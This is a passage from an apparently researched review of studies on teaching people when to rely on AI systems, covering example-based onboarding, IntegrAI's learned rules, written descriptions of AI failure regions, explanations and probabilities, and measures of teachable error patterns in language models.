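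The researchers propose repeating the experiment with error patterns that are harder to spot, such as errors caused by unusual characters in the labels, and telling some participants what the pattern is. If easy errors reduced bids only when people could not work out the pattern, the problem would be unpredictability, and teaching people which subjects a model is weak in might fix it. People would seem to dislike unhumanlike mistakes in themselves if easy errors reduced bids even among those who knew the pattern.

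## Teaching error regions through examples and written lessons

People who cannot predict where an AI system will fail may benefit from *onboarding*, a short course they take before working with the system to learn when to rely on it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents such a course for people who answer questions with an AI's help. An algorithm picks a few questions to show them, and after each one they write down a lesson about when to rely on the AI. To pick well, the algorithm has to predict what people will learn from each question, so the researchers began with a model of the learner.

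### A learner who remembers examples

In this model, a person starts with a habit, such as relying on the AI whenever a question looks hard. Each example they study then overrides that habit for similar questions. Someone who has seen the AI fail on a question about flowers will answer the next question about flowers themselves, but follow their old habit for questions about football.

Let *K(x, z_i)* measure how similar a new question *x* seems to a remembered example *z_i*. The example applies to the question if *K(x, z_i)* is above a threshold *γ_i*. The person then decides by the rule

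*r(x) = the weighted vote of the examples that apply, or g₀(x) if none do*

where *r(x)* is 1 if the person lets the AI answer and 0 if they answer themselves, and *g₀* is the habit. More similar examples count for more in the vote. If an example with a similarity of 0.9 favours the AI, and two with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 favour answering alone, the person answers alone, because 1.1 is more than 0.9.

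The threshold sets the example's *radius*, or how far the person generalizes from it. A higher threshold gives a smaller radius. After the question about flowers, someone with a small radius might distrust the AI only on flowers, while someone with a large one might distrust it on all of biology. People set the radius mentally, and no one can observe it, so a good lesson has to show how far to generalize as well as whether the AI was right.

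The idea that people consult individual memories comes from psychology. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) analysed the choices of 20 people who played four virtual slot machines with changing payouts. A model in which people recall one earlier result fitted all 20 players better than one in which they keep a running average. In a second experiment, a photograph that people had first seen with a much earlier win made them more likely to return to the machine that had paid out. However, the model selects memories by recency, not by similarity to the current choice, so it supports only part of the learner that Mozannar and colleagues describe.

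### Choosing the examples

The algorithm works from a set of questions for which it knows whether the AI is right and, ideally, how likely the person is to be right. It first marks who should answer each question, then builds the course one example at a time:

1. It predicts what the person would do on every question, given their habit and the examples chosen so far.
2. For each possible new example and radius, it calculates how many mistakes the person would avoid by learning it.
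3. It adds the best combination and starts again.

This procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead. Suppose an example about flowers would prevent six mistakes, one about trees would prevent five, and one about football would prevent three. The flower example also prevents four of the five mistakes that the tree example would. The algorithm picks flowers first and then football, because the tree example would now prevent only one more mistake.

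A *consistency condition* limits the radius. For at least a share *α* of the questions within it, the right choice between using and avoiding the AI must be the same as for the example. With *α* = 1, a region where the person should avoid the AI cannot contain any question on which they should use it, which makes the region easier to describe in a rule. With *α* = 0, there is no condition, and the course can reach high accuracy with fewer examples, but its regions may mix both kinds of question.

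For *α* = 1, the researchers prove that the greedy choice cannot be too far from the best one:

*L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(best) + (1/e) · L(none)*

Here *L* is the number of mistakes a person makes after studying the chosen examples, the best possible set of the same size, or no examples. Since 1 − 1/*e* is about 63%, the greedy course achieves at least 63% of the largest possible improvement. If someone makes 40 mistakes without a course and would make 10 after the best nine examples, they will make at most 21 after the nine chosen greedily.

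This is because if nine examples can together close the gap, one of them must close at least a ninth of it. The greedy algorithm picks an example at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most 8/9 of the gap. After nine steps, at most (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, remains. For longer courses, this limit rises towards 1/*e*, or about 37%. The argument holds only if an extra example never makes things worse. With a lower *α*, the guarantee may fail because an example can teach the wrong choice for some questions near it.

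The guarantee applies only to learners who generalize exactly as the algorithm requires. To see what happens when learners generalize differently, the researchers simulated people who were more accurate than the AI overall but relied on it too much. After 30 examples chosen with *α* = 0, they measured how far these learners fell short of someone who always knew whether to use the AI.

| Condition | Shortfall in accuracy (percentage points) |
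|---|---|
| The algorithm knows the person's habit and skill | 6.4 |
| It does not know the habit | 6.9 |
| The person generalizes too far or not far enough | 9.7 |
| The algorithm does not know the person's skill | 13.5 |
| All three problems at once | 15.1 |
| No course | 16.7 |

Information about where people themselves make mistakes was much more useful than information about their habits. The algorithm had neither in the experiment with real people. This probably did less harm than you would expect from the table, because the AI in that experiment was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so the better choice hardly depended on the person's skill.

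### What a lesson looks like

The participants answered questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers removed one supporting sentence from each passage but always left the answer in. People could not always tell which words were the answer, so they had a reason to use the AI.

One of the best real models for this task had only a few small error regions, so the researchers simulated an AI instead. A clustering algorithm sorted the passages into 11 topics, and the researchers randomly chose whether the AI would always be right or always be wrong on each topic. A correct lesson was therefore "the AI is good at this topic" or "the AI is bad at this topic".

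Each lesson has four steps, as in this example about plants:

1. The person reads about two groups of flowering plants and decides which is native to more continents. They can answer or press a button that lets the AI answer, but they cannot see its answer first.
2. They see the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They see two contrasting examples that mark the edge of the region. The AI fails on the first, about citrus fruit, which is just similar enough to belong. It succeeds on the second, about an aquifer in Nebraska, which lies just outside. A list shows typical words from the region, such as "shrubs" and "flowering".
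4. They write a rule, for example that the AI is bad at flowers but not at geography.

The word list and the highlights in the contrasting examples come from LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME removes words from a text at random, records how the model's prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. In one test, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues also use the weights to choose a small, varied set of examples that represents a model's behaviour, but they don't account for what the person already knows or believes.

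### The experiment

The researchers recruited 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three conditions:

- People with full lessons worked through nine examples from the greedy algorithm, using the four steps above.
- People with LIME lessons answered nine questions that LIME had selected, saw highlighted words and feedback, and wrote a lesson each time. They then read nine more examples, but saw no contrasting examples or word lists.
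- People with no lessons went straight to the test, where they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven and wrong on eight. People who had written lessons could reread them during the test, but could not see the AI's answers.

The score is again F1, here based on the words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Keith County Nebraska" and someone selects "Keith County", both selected words are right but they are only two of the three correct words, so the F1 is 0.8. The figures below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI alone scored 46.7.

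| | Full lessons | LIME lessons | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wrote accurate lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| F1 on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

People with full lessons scored about the same overall as those who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar interprets this as evidence that the course taught people to anticipate the AI's answers as well as if they had seen them. But the groups differed both in whether they had lessons and in whether they saw the answers, so lessons may have helped about as much as seeing the answers did, or neither may have helped. A fourth group with no lessons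 and no visible answers would have distinguished these possibilities.

People given full lessons scored 10 points higher on the questions they answered themselves than people given none. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognize when not to use the AI. However, they point out that people who could see the AI's answer may have pressed the button when they agreed with it, to avoid selecting the answer by hand. Many easy questions would then count as answered by the AI, leaving people to answer the ones where they disagreed with it.

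The comparison with LIME lessons avoids this problem, since neither group saw the AI's answers. The group given full lessons did 5.3 points better overall, with a margin of error of roughly 4.8. This supports the full course over the LIME version but does not show which part of the full course helped. The two courses used different examples, and only the full course had contrasting examples and word lists. A list that includes "shrubs", "flowering" and "plants" nearly names the topic, so such lists could explain much of the difference in how many people wrote accurate lessons.

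### Did accurate lessons raise people's scores?

Among the 50 people with full lessons, the 25 who wrote accurate lessons had an overall F1 of 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. The difference is statistically significant, and Mozannar told MIT News that teaching has a significant impact when it succeeds. But only the course was randomly assigned, and careful readers may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly, even if the lessons don't help them. The researchers did not measure how well people did without the AI, so they could not adjust for differences in ability.

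The AI's score of 46.7 is what seven right answers out of 15 would give, so its wrong answers seem to have earned nothing. This makes it possible to estimate from the averages how many of its right and wrong answers people used.

| Average per person | Accurate lessons | Inaccurate lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI where it was right (of 7) | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Used the AI where it was wrong (of 8) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
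| Answered themselves (of 15) | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| F1 on their own answers | 73.9 | 60.6 |

Both groups got about the same number of right answers from the AI. People with accurate lessons avoided about 0.7 more of its wrong answers. They got 74% of the questions they answered themselves right, so avoiding those wrong answers gave them about half an extra correct answer. The groups' total scores differed by about 1.4 questions, so better decisions about when to use the AI explain perhaps a third of the difference.

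Most of the rest comes from higher scores on people's own answers. Knowing where the AI fails does not help anyone find an answer in a passage. People with accurate lessons also spent less time on each question, about 32 seconds compared with 41. Both results could be expected if these people were simply better readers. The lessons may still have helped indirectly, for example if people used them to decide to give the AI the questions they found hard and keep the ones they could answer.

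Researchers could test the effect of accurate lessons directly by giving randomly chosen people a correct set written by someone else. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) comes closer to such a test because it compares people by the training they received, not by how much they learned from it. Novices in cancer diagnosis who trained with an AI's help were later better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones. But they did not study written lessons, so the result supports practice with an AI more than it supports this course.

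### How lessons went wrong

The researchers judged the lessons without seeing anyone's test scores. Of the 25 people whose full lessons were inaccurate, 11 had written explanations that the researchers could not understand, although their answers suggested they had taken the task seriously. The other 14 had drawn the wrong boundary or noticed the wrong feature. Some lessons were too broad. One, for example, said the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about a particular group, such as musicians. Others were too narrow, or described the type of question or answer instead of the topic.

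In the model's terms, a lesson that is too broad or too narrow has the wrong radius. A lesson about the type of question reflects a different idea of similarity, and changing the radius cannot correct that. Someone who thinks the AI failed on the plants because it had to compare two things will also expect it to fail when comparing two film directors. The algorithm groups passages by topic, so it would not treat those questions as similar.

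The teaching materials may have caused some of these mistakes. In the researchers' illustration, the lesson about plants also says that the AI is bad at chemistry. That idea probably comes from the citrus passage, which begins with citric acid, while every word in the list concerns plants. According to the same screen, the AI is correct on examples less similar than the citrus one. This is true of the aquifer example but not of the other topics on which the AI always fails.

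People thus disagreed about these regions even with feedback and hints, much as the computer science students did when they described slices of images. The task was also easier than it would be with most real systems, whose errors rarely follow topics so exactly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, responded to such disagreement by having a language model write the descriptions.

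### When people do not follow their own rules

People with accurate lessons still used the AI on nearly half of the questions it got wrong. Someone who used it on exactly the seven questions it got right, and scored 60 on the other eight, would have an overall F1 of about 79, compared with the 62.8 these people achieved. Mozannar told MIT News that even people who had learned accurate lessons did not always follow them, and the researchers did not know why.

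One possible reason is that the lessons did not cover every question. Nine examples can come from at most nine of the 11 topics, so people may have had to rely on their habits for the other topics. They may also have had trouble deciding which lesson applied. For example, a passage about a botanist who played professional football could fall under plants or sport.

Some people may have had good reason to break their rules. The passage had sentences missing, so they could not always work out the answer, and a wrong answer scored nothing whether it was theirs or the AI's. Someone with no idea of the answer lost nothing by pressing the button, even on a topic where they thought the AI was usually wrong. Pressing it also took less effort than rereading the passage.

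Remembered examples can also interfere with a rule that people know. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) discusses experiments in which people learned 12 examples and a rule that always worked for sorting drawings. When new drawings fitted the rule, people recognized them faster if they also resembled the examples in ways irrelevant to the rule. But people made mistakes on only 5–9% of the drawings, so such interference is unlikely to explain why people used the AI on nearly half of the questions it got wrong.

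Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking people before each test question whether they expect the AI to answer it correctly, a measure Stringham and colleagues propose. If people predicted a failure and pressed the button anyway, they probably had no better answer or wanted to save effort. If they predicted a success on a topic where, according to their own lesson, the AI was bad, they had not connected the lesson to the question.

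## Learning rules from the cases where people relied on the AI wrongly

Half of the people who took the 2022 course wrote inaccurate lessons, and the algorithm chose their examples without information about how they had used the AI beforehand. IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues presented in 2023, addresses both problems. It uses records of when people rely on an AI before they receive any training to search for kinds of input where that reliance leads to mistakes. A language model then describes each kind, so people don't have to write their own lessons.

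### Recording the habit

In the researchers' main experiment, people looked at blurred photographs taken from a car and decided whether each one showed a traffic light. For each photograph, IntegrAI needs the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer people give without the AI, and whether they use the AI when they can. The experiment recorded whether people used the AI through a button marked "Use AI Answer".

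The researchers had 25 people judge images without the AI and then with it, which gave complete records for 400 images. They trained random forests on these records to predict people's answers and habits for the rest of the dataset, so most of the habits IntegrAI learned from were estimates. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Mozannar calls the amount of available data the biggest limitation of this kind of training.

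### What a habit costs

IntegrAI scores a possible region *N* by its *gain*:

*G(N) = Σ [loss with the old habit − loss with the new rule]*

The sum covers all examples in the region. The rule is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". If the loss is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of mistakes people would avoid by following the rule.

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of highways at night. People alone get 80 of them right, and the AI gets 60 right. If people rely on the AI for a representative half of the photographs, they make 10 mistakes of their own and accept 20 of the AI's. The rule "ignore the AI" would reduce the total from 30 to 20, a gain of 10. If people already ignored the AI on these photographs, the gain would be zero, even though the AI is wrong on 40% of them. Domino would still search for such a region because it uses only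 the AI's errors.

A region can also have a high gain when the AI makes few errors. If the AI is right about 95 of 100 photographs and people who ignore it get 80 right, the rule "use the AI" gains 15 correct answers. So IntegrAI's regions can correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance, and some are not places where the AI often fails.

### The shape of a region

IntegrAI turns each example into an embedding *e* and adds the AI's advice *a* as further coordinates. A region has a centre *c*, a radius *γ* and a list of weights *w*, one for each coordinate. An example belongs to the region if

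*‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ*

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each coordinate's distance from the centre by that coordinate's weight. In an example with only two coordinates, darkness and traffic, the region has a radius of 0.5. A photograph that differs from the centre by 0.1 in darkness and 0.6 in traffic is 0.61 away if both weights are 1, so it falls outside. With a weight of 3 for darkness and 0.5 for traffic, the distance is 0.42 and the photograph falls inside. The weights let the region include roads with different amounts of traffic while allowing only small differences in darkness. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and few have such a plain meaning.

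The description includes the AI's advice, so a region can also include night scenes where the AI reports no traffic light and exclude those where it reports one.

Three limits keep the regions useful for teaching. Each region must contain a share of the data within a set range, such as 1% to 20%, and its gain must reach a set minimum. As in the 2022 course, the same choice must also be best for at least a share *α* of the region's examples.

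The *α* limit is harder to meet for regions where people should use the AI. The method counts "use the AI" as the best choice only when the AI is right and the person is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, it counts "ignore the AI" as the best choice. In a later experiment, one region covered marketing questions, and the AI got 92% of them right while people got 40%. People were wrong on only 60% of these questions, so "use the AI" could be the best choice for at most 60%. With *α* at 80%, a value the researchers used in one computer test, IntegrAI would have had to reject this region despite the AI's large advantage.

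To find a region, an algorithm adjusts the centre, radius and weights in small steps. IntegrAI counts examples near the edge as partly inside, because if each were simply in or out, a small step would often change nothing and wouldn't show which way to adjust. An example 0.1 inside the edge counts as 88% in, and one 0.1 outside counts as 12% in. Regions that break the limits lose points. The algorithm searches once for a "use the AI" region and once for an "ignore the AI" region, and keeps the better one.

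Like the 2022 algorithm, IntegrAI adds regions greedily, one at a time, and recalculates the gains after each one. Where regions overlap, the rule that most of them share applies.

The researchers tested the search on simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that did well in daytime and badly on highways. They scored how well the regions it found matched the planted ones, with 0 meaning no better than random grouping and 1 meaning a perfect match. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on exam questions but only 0.02 on road images, where Domino scored 0.05. IntegrAI did better than Domino on both by a second measure, but neither method came close to recovering the planted regions in the road images.

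### From a region to a sentence

A region defined by hundreds of numbers is no use to a person, so IntegrAI describes it in a loop:

1. A language model reads captions of 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a short description that separates them.
2. IntegrAI turns the description into an embedding. It then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst.
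3. It adds these two counterexamples to the lists, and the language model writes a new description.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the loop with a region of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and several kinds of weather, but not the absence of cars, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The counterexample from outside the region was a city street at night with many cars, and the one from inside was a highway on a clear night. The second description contrasted clear highways with busy city streets. The third described driving at night on a "clear and uncongested highway" in various weather, which is closer but also fits highways with a few cars.

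In a separate test, the method had to name the object that a group of photographs had in common. It described photographs of apples as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" when given them. Outside examples improved the descriptions on every measure, while extra rounds of the loop added little.

The descriptions in the traffic-light experiment were much vaguer. They came from an earlier version of the instructions to the language model. One described city streets and highways with "varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph of a road. Most of the ten also mention traffic lights, but people can't use that detail to decide whether to trust the AI, because they are still trying to work out whether the blurred photograph shows a traffic light.

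### The card and the lessons

Before the lessons, people practise the task and read a *human-AI card*. It describes the AI's inputs, outputs, training data and training objective. It also gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on groups where it does unusually well or badly.

The traffic-light card listed average accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. The AI was correct on 86% of images with no traffic light, 90% of those with more than five, and 62% of those with one to four. Users could not look up the number of lights before answering, but they could infer that the AI often misses lights when there are only a few, so they had more reason to doubt a "no" from the AI than a "yes".

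Each lesson covers one region. As in the 2022 course, people judge an example and get feedback, but now they see the AI's answer before they decide. They then read IntegrAI's rule and description for the region instead of writing their own rule. They also see how accurate people and the AI are in that region, along with a gallery of other examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they answered wrongly. IntegrAI can also show a region's rule and description as a recommendation while people work, whenever an input falls in that region.

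### Detecting traffic lights

The researchers recruited four groups of 50 people on Prolific, and each person judged 20 images per condition. One group worked both alone and with the AI. A second took the lessons and then worked both with and without recommendations. A third took shorter lessons based on Domino's regions, and a fourth got recommendations but no lessons. Everyone saw the human-AI card.

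| | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image | Corrected *p*, compared with untrained people using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – | 0.272 |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 | 0.455 |
| People with the AI, no training | 77.2% | 17% | 7.8 | – |
| IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 26% | 5.9 | 0.042 |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 67% | 7.6 | 0.268 |
| Lessons with Domino regions | 80.4% | 24% | 6.8 | 0.261 |
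| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21% | 8.7 | 0.206 |

People who took the IntegrAI lessons were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than untrained people who used the AI, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Part of this gap exists because untrained people did slightly worse with the AI than without it. Those who took the lessons were 4.1 points more accurate than people working without the AI. The researchers did not test this second difference, and the standard errors suggest a margin of error about as large as the difference.

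Mozannar and colleagues argue that the improvement did not come from practice alone, because the Domino group also practised and did not improve significantly. But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the groups differ. The published table has no test of the difference between the two kinds of lesson, which was 2.2 points, and the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 3.7. The Domino group also only judged examples and got feedback, without descriptions, accuracy figures or galleries, so even a clear advantage for IntegrAI could have come from fuller lessons rather than better regions.

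The results also don't show how the lessons helped. People who took them used the AI's answer on 9% more of the images. On their own, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so using the AI on a random 9% more images would have barely changed overall accuracy. If the effect is real, people must have become better at choosing when to use the AI or better at spotting traffic lights. Comparing accuracy inside and outside the regions would help show which, but the researchers report only overall accuracy.

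A simulated person who was right about 80% of road images reached about 82% by following ten IntegrAI rules exactly. Real people may gain more because their mistakes follow patterns, while the simulated person's were random. Still, the descriptions were vague and the simulated gain was small, so knowledge of the regions probably doesn't explain all of the 5.4 points.

Showing recommendations after the lessons did not improve accuracy further. People then used the AI on two thirds of the images, and their accuracy of 79.9% was close to the AI's.

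### Answering exam questions

In the second experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects with the help of GPT-3.5, which gave its answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers chose five subjects where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between. The course had seven lessons, and people answered 15 questions per condition.

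| | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% | – | – |
| People alone | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| People with the AI, no training | 75.0% | 40% | 23.6 |
| IntegrAI lessons | 74.4% | 41% | 21.0 |
| IntegrAI lessons and recommendations | 73.7% | 35% | 22.9 |
| Recommendations only | 69.8% | 34% | 29.5 |

The lessons made no difference to accuracy. The researchers attribute this partly to the 20-point gap between people and the AI. People who are much weaker than the AI have fewer chances to improve on its answers, even if they know where it fails.

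Other experiments show that such gaps matter. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 420 newer papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

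There was still room to improve despite the wide gap. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 87% of the questions. Nobody can always tell which one is right, and both probably make more mistakes on hard questions, but 75% is well below 87%.

The second possible reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations already warned people. The model sometimes wrote that a question lacked information needed to answer it, such as which president it meant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people that partly supports this. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than they did without an explanation. GPT-3.5's admissions of doubt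 may also have reduced reliance, but its confident explanations of wrong answers probably increased it. Repeating the GPT-3.5 experiment without explanations would show which effect was stronger.

The human-AI card is a simpler explanation, and the researchers mention that it may have helped the untrained group. The card for this experiment listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, including 85% for management and marketing, 86% for psychology and sociology, 60% for elementary mathematics and 42% for global facts. Many of the regions IntegrAI found covered the same subjects, so people without lessons had already read much of what the lessons taught. The experiment therefore tests whether lessons add anything to a short table, not whether people benefit from knowing where the model fails.

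The quality of the descriptions may also have limited how well the lessons worked. In a later reanalysis, Stringham and colleagues found that IntegrAI's descriptions only moderately matched known failure patterns, though studying them still helped people predict the model's errors.

People who got recommendations without lessons scored 5.2 points lower than those who got neither, and took six seconds longer per question. The researchers call this a weakly significant negative effect, but the corrected *p* value of 0.101 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In MIT News, Mozannar suggests that recommendations alone confuse people and that people dislike being told what to do. If that were generally true, recommendations alone should also have lowered scores in the traffic-light experiment, but the group that got only recommendations there scored 4.2 points higher than the untrained group,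 though this difference was not significant either.

Bad recommendations could explain the lower score equally well. One region covered questions on "different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". In an illustration of the screen, the AI correctly answers an easy question about inherited traits, but the recommendation is to ignore the AI because the question falls in this region.

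### Descriptions written by people

IntegrAI has to find its regions, describe them and teach them, and a failure at any step can hide the value of the others. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) avoided the first two steps by choosing the regions themselves and simulating an AI that failed in them. During the task, they showed short *behaviour descriptions*, such as a statement that the model is 20% accurate for this type of input.

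The 225 participants worked without an AI, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions. Each combination of task and condition had 25 participants, though the researchers later excluded 16 people in total. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak group, and 1 of 5 in another, so its accuracy was 73%, although participants read that it was 90%.

| Task | Weak groups | Result |
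|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | People with descriptions did about 14 points better than people without an AI |
| Classify satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identify birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | People with descriptions did about 8 points better than people without an AI |

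People who had the AI with descriptions did not do significantly better overall in any task than people who had the AI without them. The experiment therefore shows that an AI with descriptions can help, but not that the descriptions improved overall accuracy.

The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but those who saw only the AI's answers often followed its mistakes. Adding the descriptions restored accuracy. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help and noticed the AI's mistakes anyway, so a warning added little.

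The descriptions did not help people with the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its answer and expected to be right 80% of the time. Someone who did this in both weak groups and accepted the AI's other answers would have gotten 26 out of 30 right, compared with the AI's 22. People therefore failed to use correct descriptions of the AI's errors even though using them required no skill at spotting fake reviews.

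The researchers also report that, unexpectedly, people with descriptions relied more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. They suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its failures are confined to known groups. If so, teaching people where an AI fails could reduce under-reliance elsewhere instead of causing it. But the evidence is weak. Both groups with an AI did better on ordinary items than people without one, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two.

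### Explanations and probabilities

Other aids give people information about a single answer instead of a region. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these aids in three experiments with university students.

In the first, 27 students tried to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation barely changed their accuracy, at 49%, but made them more confident.

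In the second, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six. Students without an AI got 25% right, and those with one got 54% to 61%. Scores did not differ significantly by whether students saw only the AI's answer, a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option.

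Students given the AI's probabilities scored 60.5%, but they would have scored 69.5% if a fixed rule had been applied to their answers. The rule was to take the AI's answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise to keep the student's. The researchers set the 10-point threshold before they looked at the students' performance, but they did not test the rule on a new group.

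In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for law schools. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six. Accuracy is

*0.6 × share of right AI answers accepted + 0.4 × share of wrong AI answers corrected*

| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
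| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanations by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanations by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%, and only the group that saw the AI's explanations beat that. This group outscored students who saw only the AI's answer mostly by accepting more right answers, which added 16 points, while correcting more wrong ones added 8. Students can check a written explanation against the text of the question. The AI's probabilities were less informative because it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

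The puzzle and law experiments used different models, and their explanations and probabilities differed in quality, so the contrast between them does not prove that explanations work for language and fail for images. Each condition had 20 students and ten hand-picked questions, so a few unusually clear explanations could have had a large effect. Still, like the players of Stall Catchers, the students who answered law questions caught some of the AI's errors without knowing its error regions, and they caught more when they had an argument to check.

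## Teaching people the failure patterns of a language model

The IntegrAI lessons did not help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5, but that result does not show why. GPT-3.5 may have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the algorithm may have described them badly, or people may have learned them without scoring any higher. Stringham and colleagues examined each possibility separately.

### Four stages and two measures

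They divide this kind of teaching into four stages:

1. Researchers choose a model and a set of questions, and separate the questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right.
2. An automatic method describes what groups of wrongly answered questions have in common.
3. Researchers turn each description into a guideline, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable. They teach people the guidelines and let them practise.
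4. A user study measures whether the teaching worked.

Teaching can only help if the first stage yields patterns that are few enough to remember and common enough to matter. Stringham and colleagues judge this with two measures. Let *W* be the questions that the model gets wrong, *C* those it gets right, and *G* those that fit a pattern. Then

*coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|*

*error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|*

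Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall within the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. The table shows both for the earlier example of an AI that gets 20 of 100 questions wrong.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error region | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| All 100 questions | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0.25 |
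| Four questions from the region | 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 |

A warning about all 100 questions would cover every error but would usually be wrong. If it covered only four questions, it would usually be right but would miss most errors.

Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of the questions that fit the pattern wrong. They set no minimum coverage. The right cutoff depends on the use. In medical diagnosis, even one error in four may deserve a warning.

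### Do teachable patterns exist?

To find out, the researchers used questions that people had already sorted into groups. Each question in MMLU, the exam collection from the IntegrAI study, has a subject label. MathCAMPS has 4,900 mathematics problems for children up to eighth grade, each labelled with one of 49 school standards.

| Model and questions | Groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 | Share of all errors |
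|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |

Three Claude 3 models had between four and seven such groups in MathCAMPS. GPT-3.5 therefore did have failure patterns that people could be taught, including in the exam collection where the lessons had failed.

But the patterns leave out most of the errors in three of the four rows. Someone who learned all five MathCAMPS patterns perfectly would get no warning about 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, and someone who learned the single pattern for GPT-4o would get no warning about 89% of its errors. A lower cutoff would cover more errors, but it would give people more rules to remember and lead them to reject more right answers.

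The labels may also miss some patterns. A model's errors could depend on the size of the numbers or the wording of a problem, which school standards don't capture. The researchers left out one standard on which accuracy was 0% because its extreme error ratio would have distorted the analysis, although such a group would be an obvious one to teach.

### Can an algorithm describe them?

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the labelled patterns:

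- **Direct prompting:** GPT-4o reads all the questions that the model got wrong and suggests what they have in common.
- **D5:** GPT-4o compares the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones and describes the differences.
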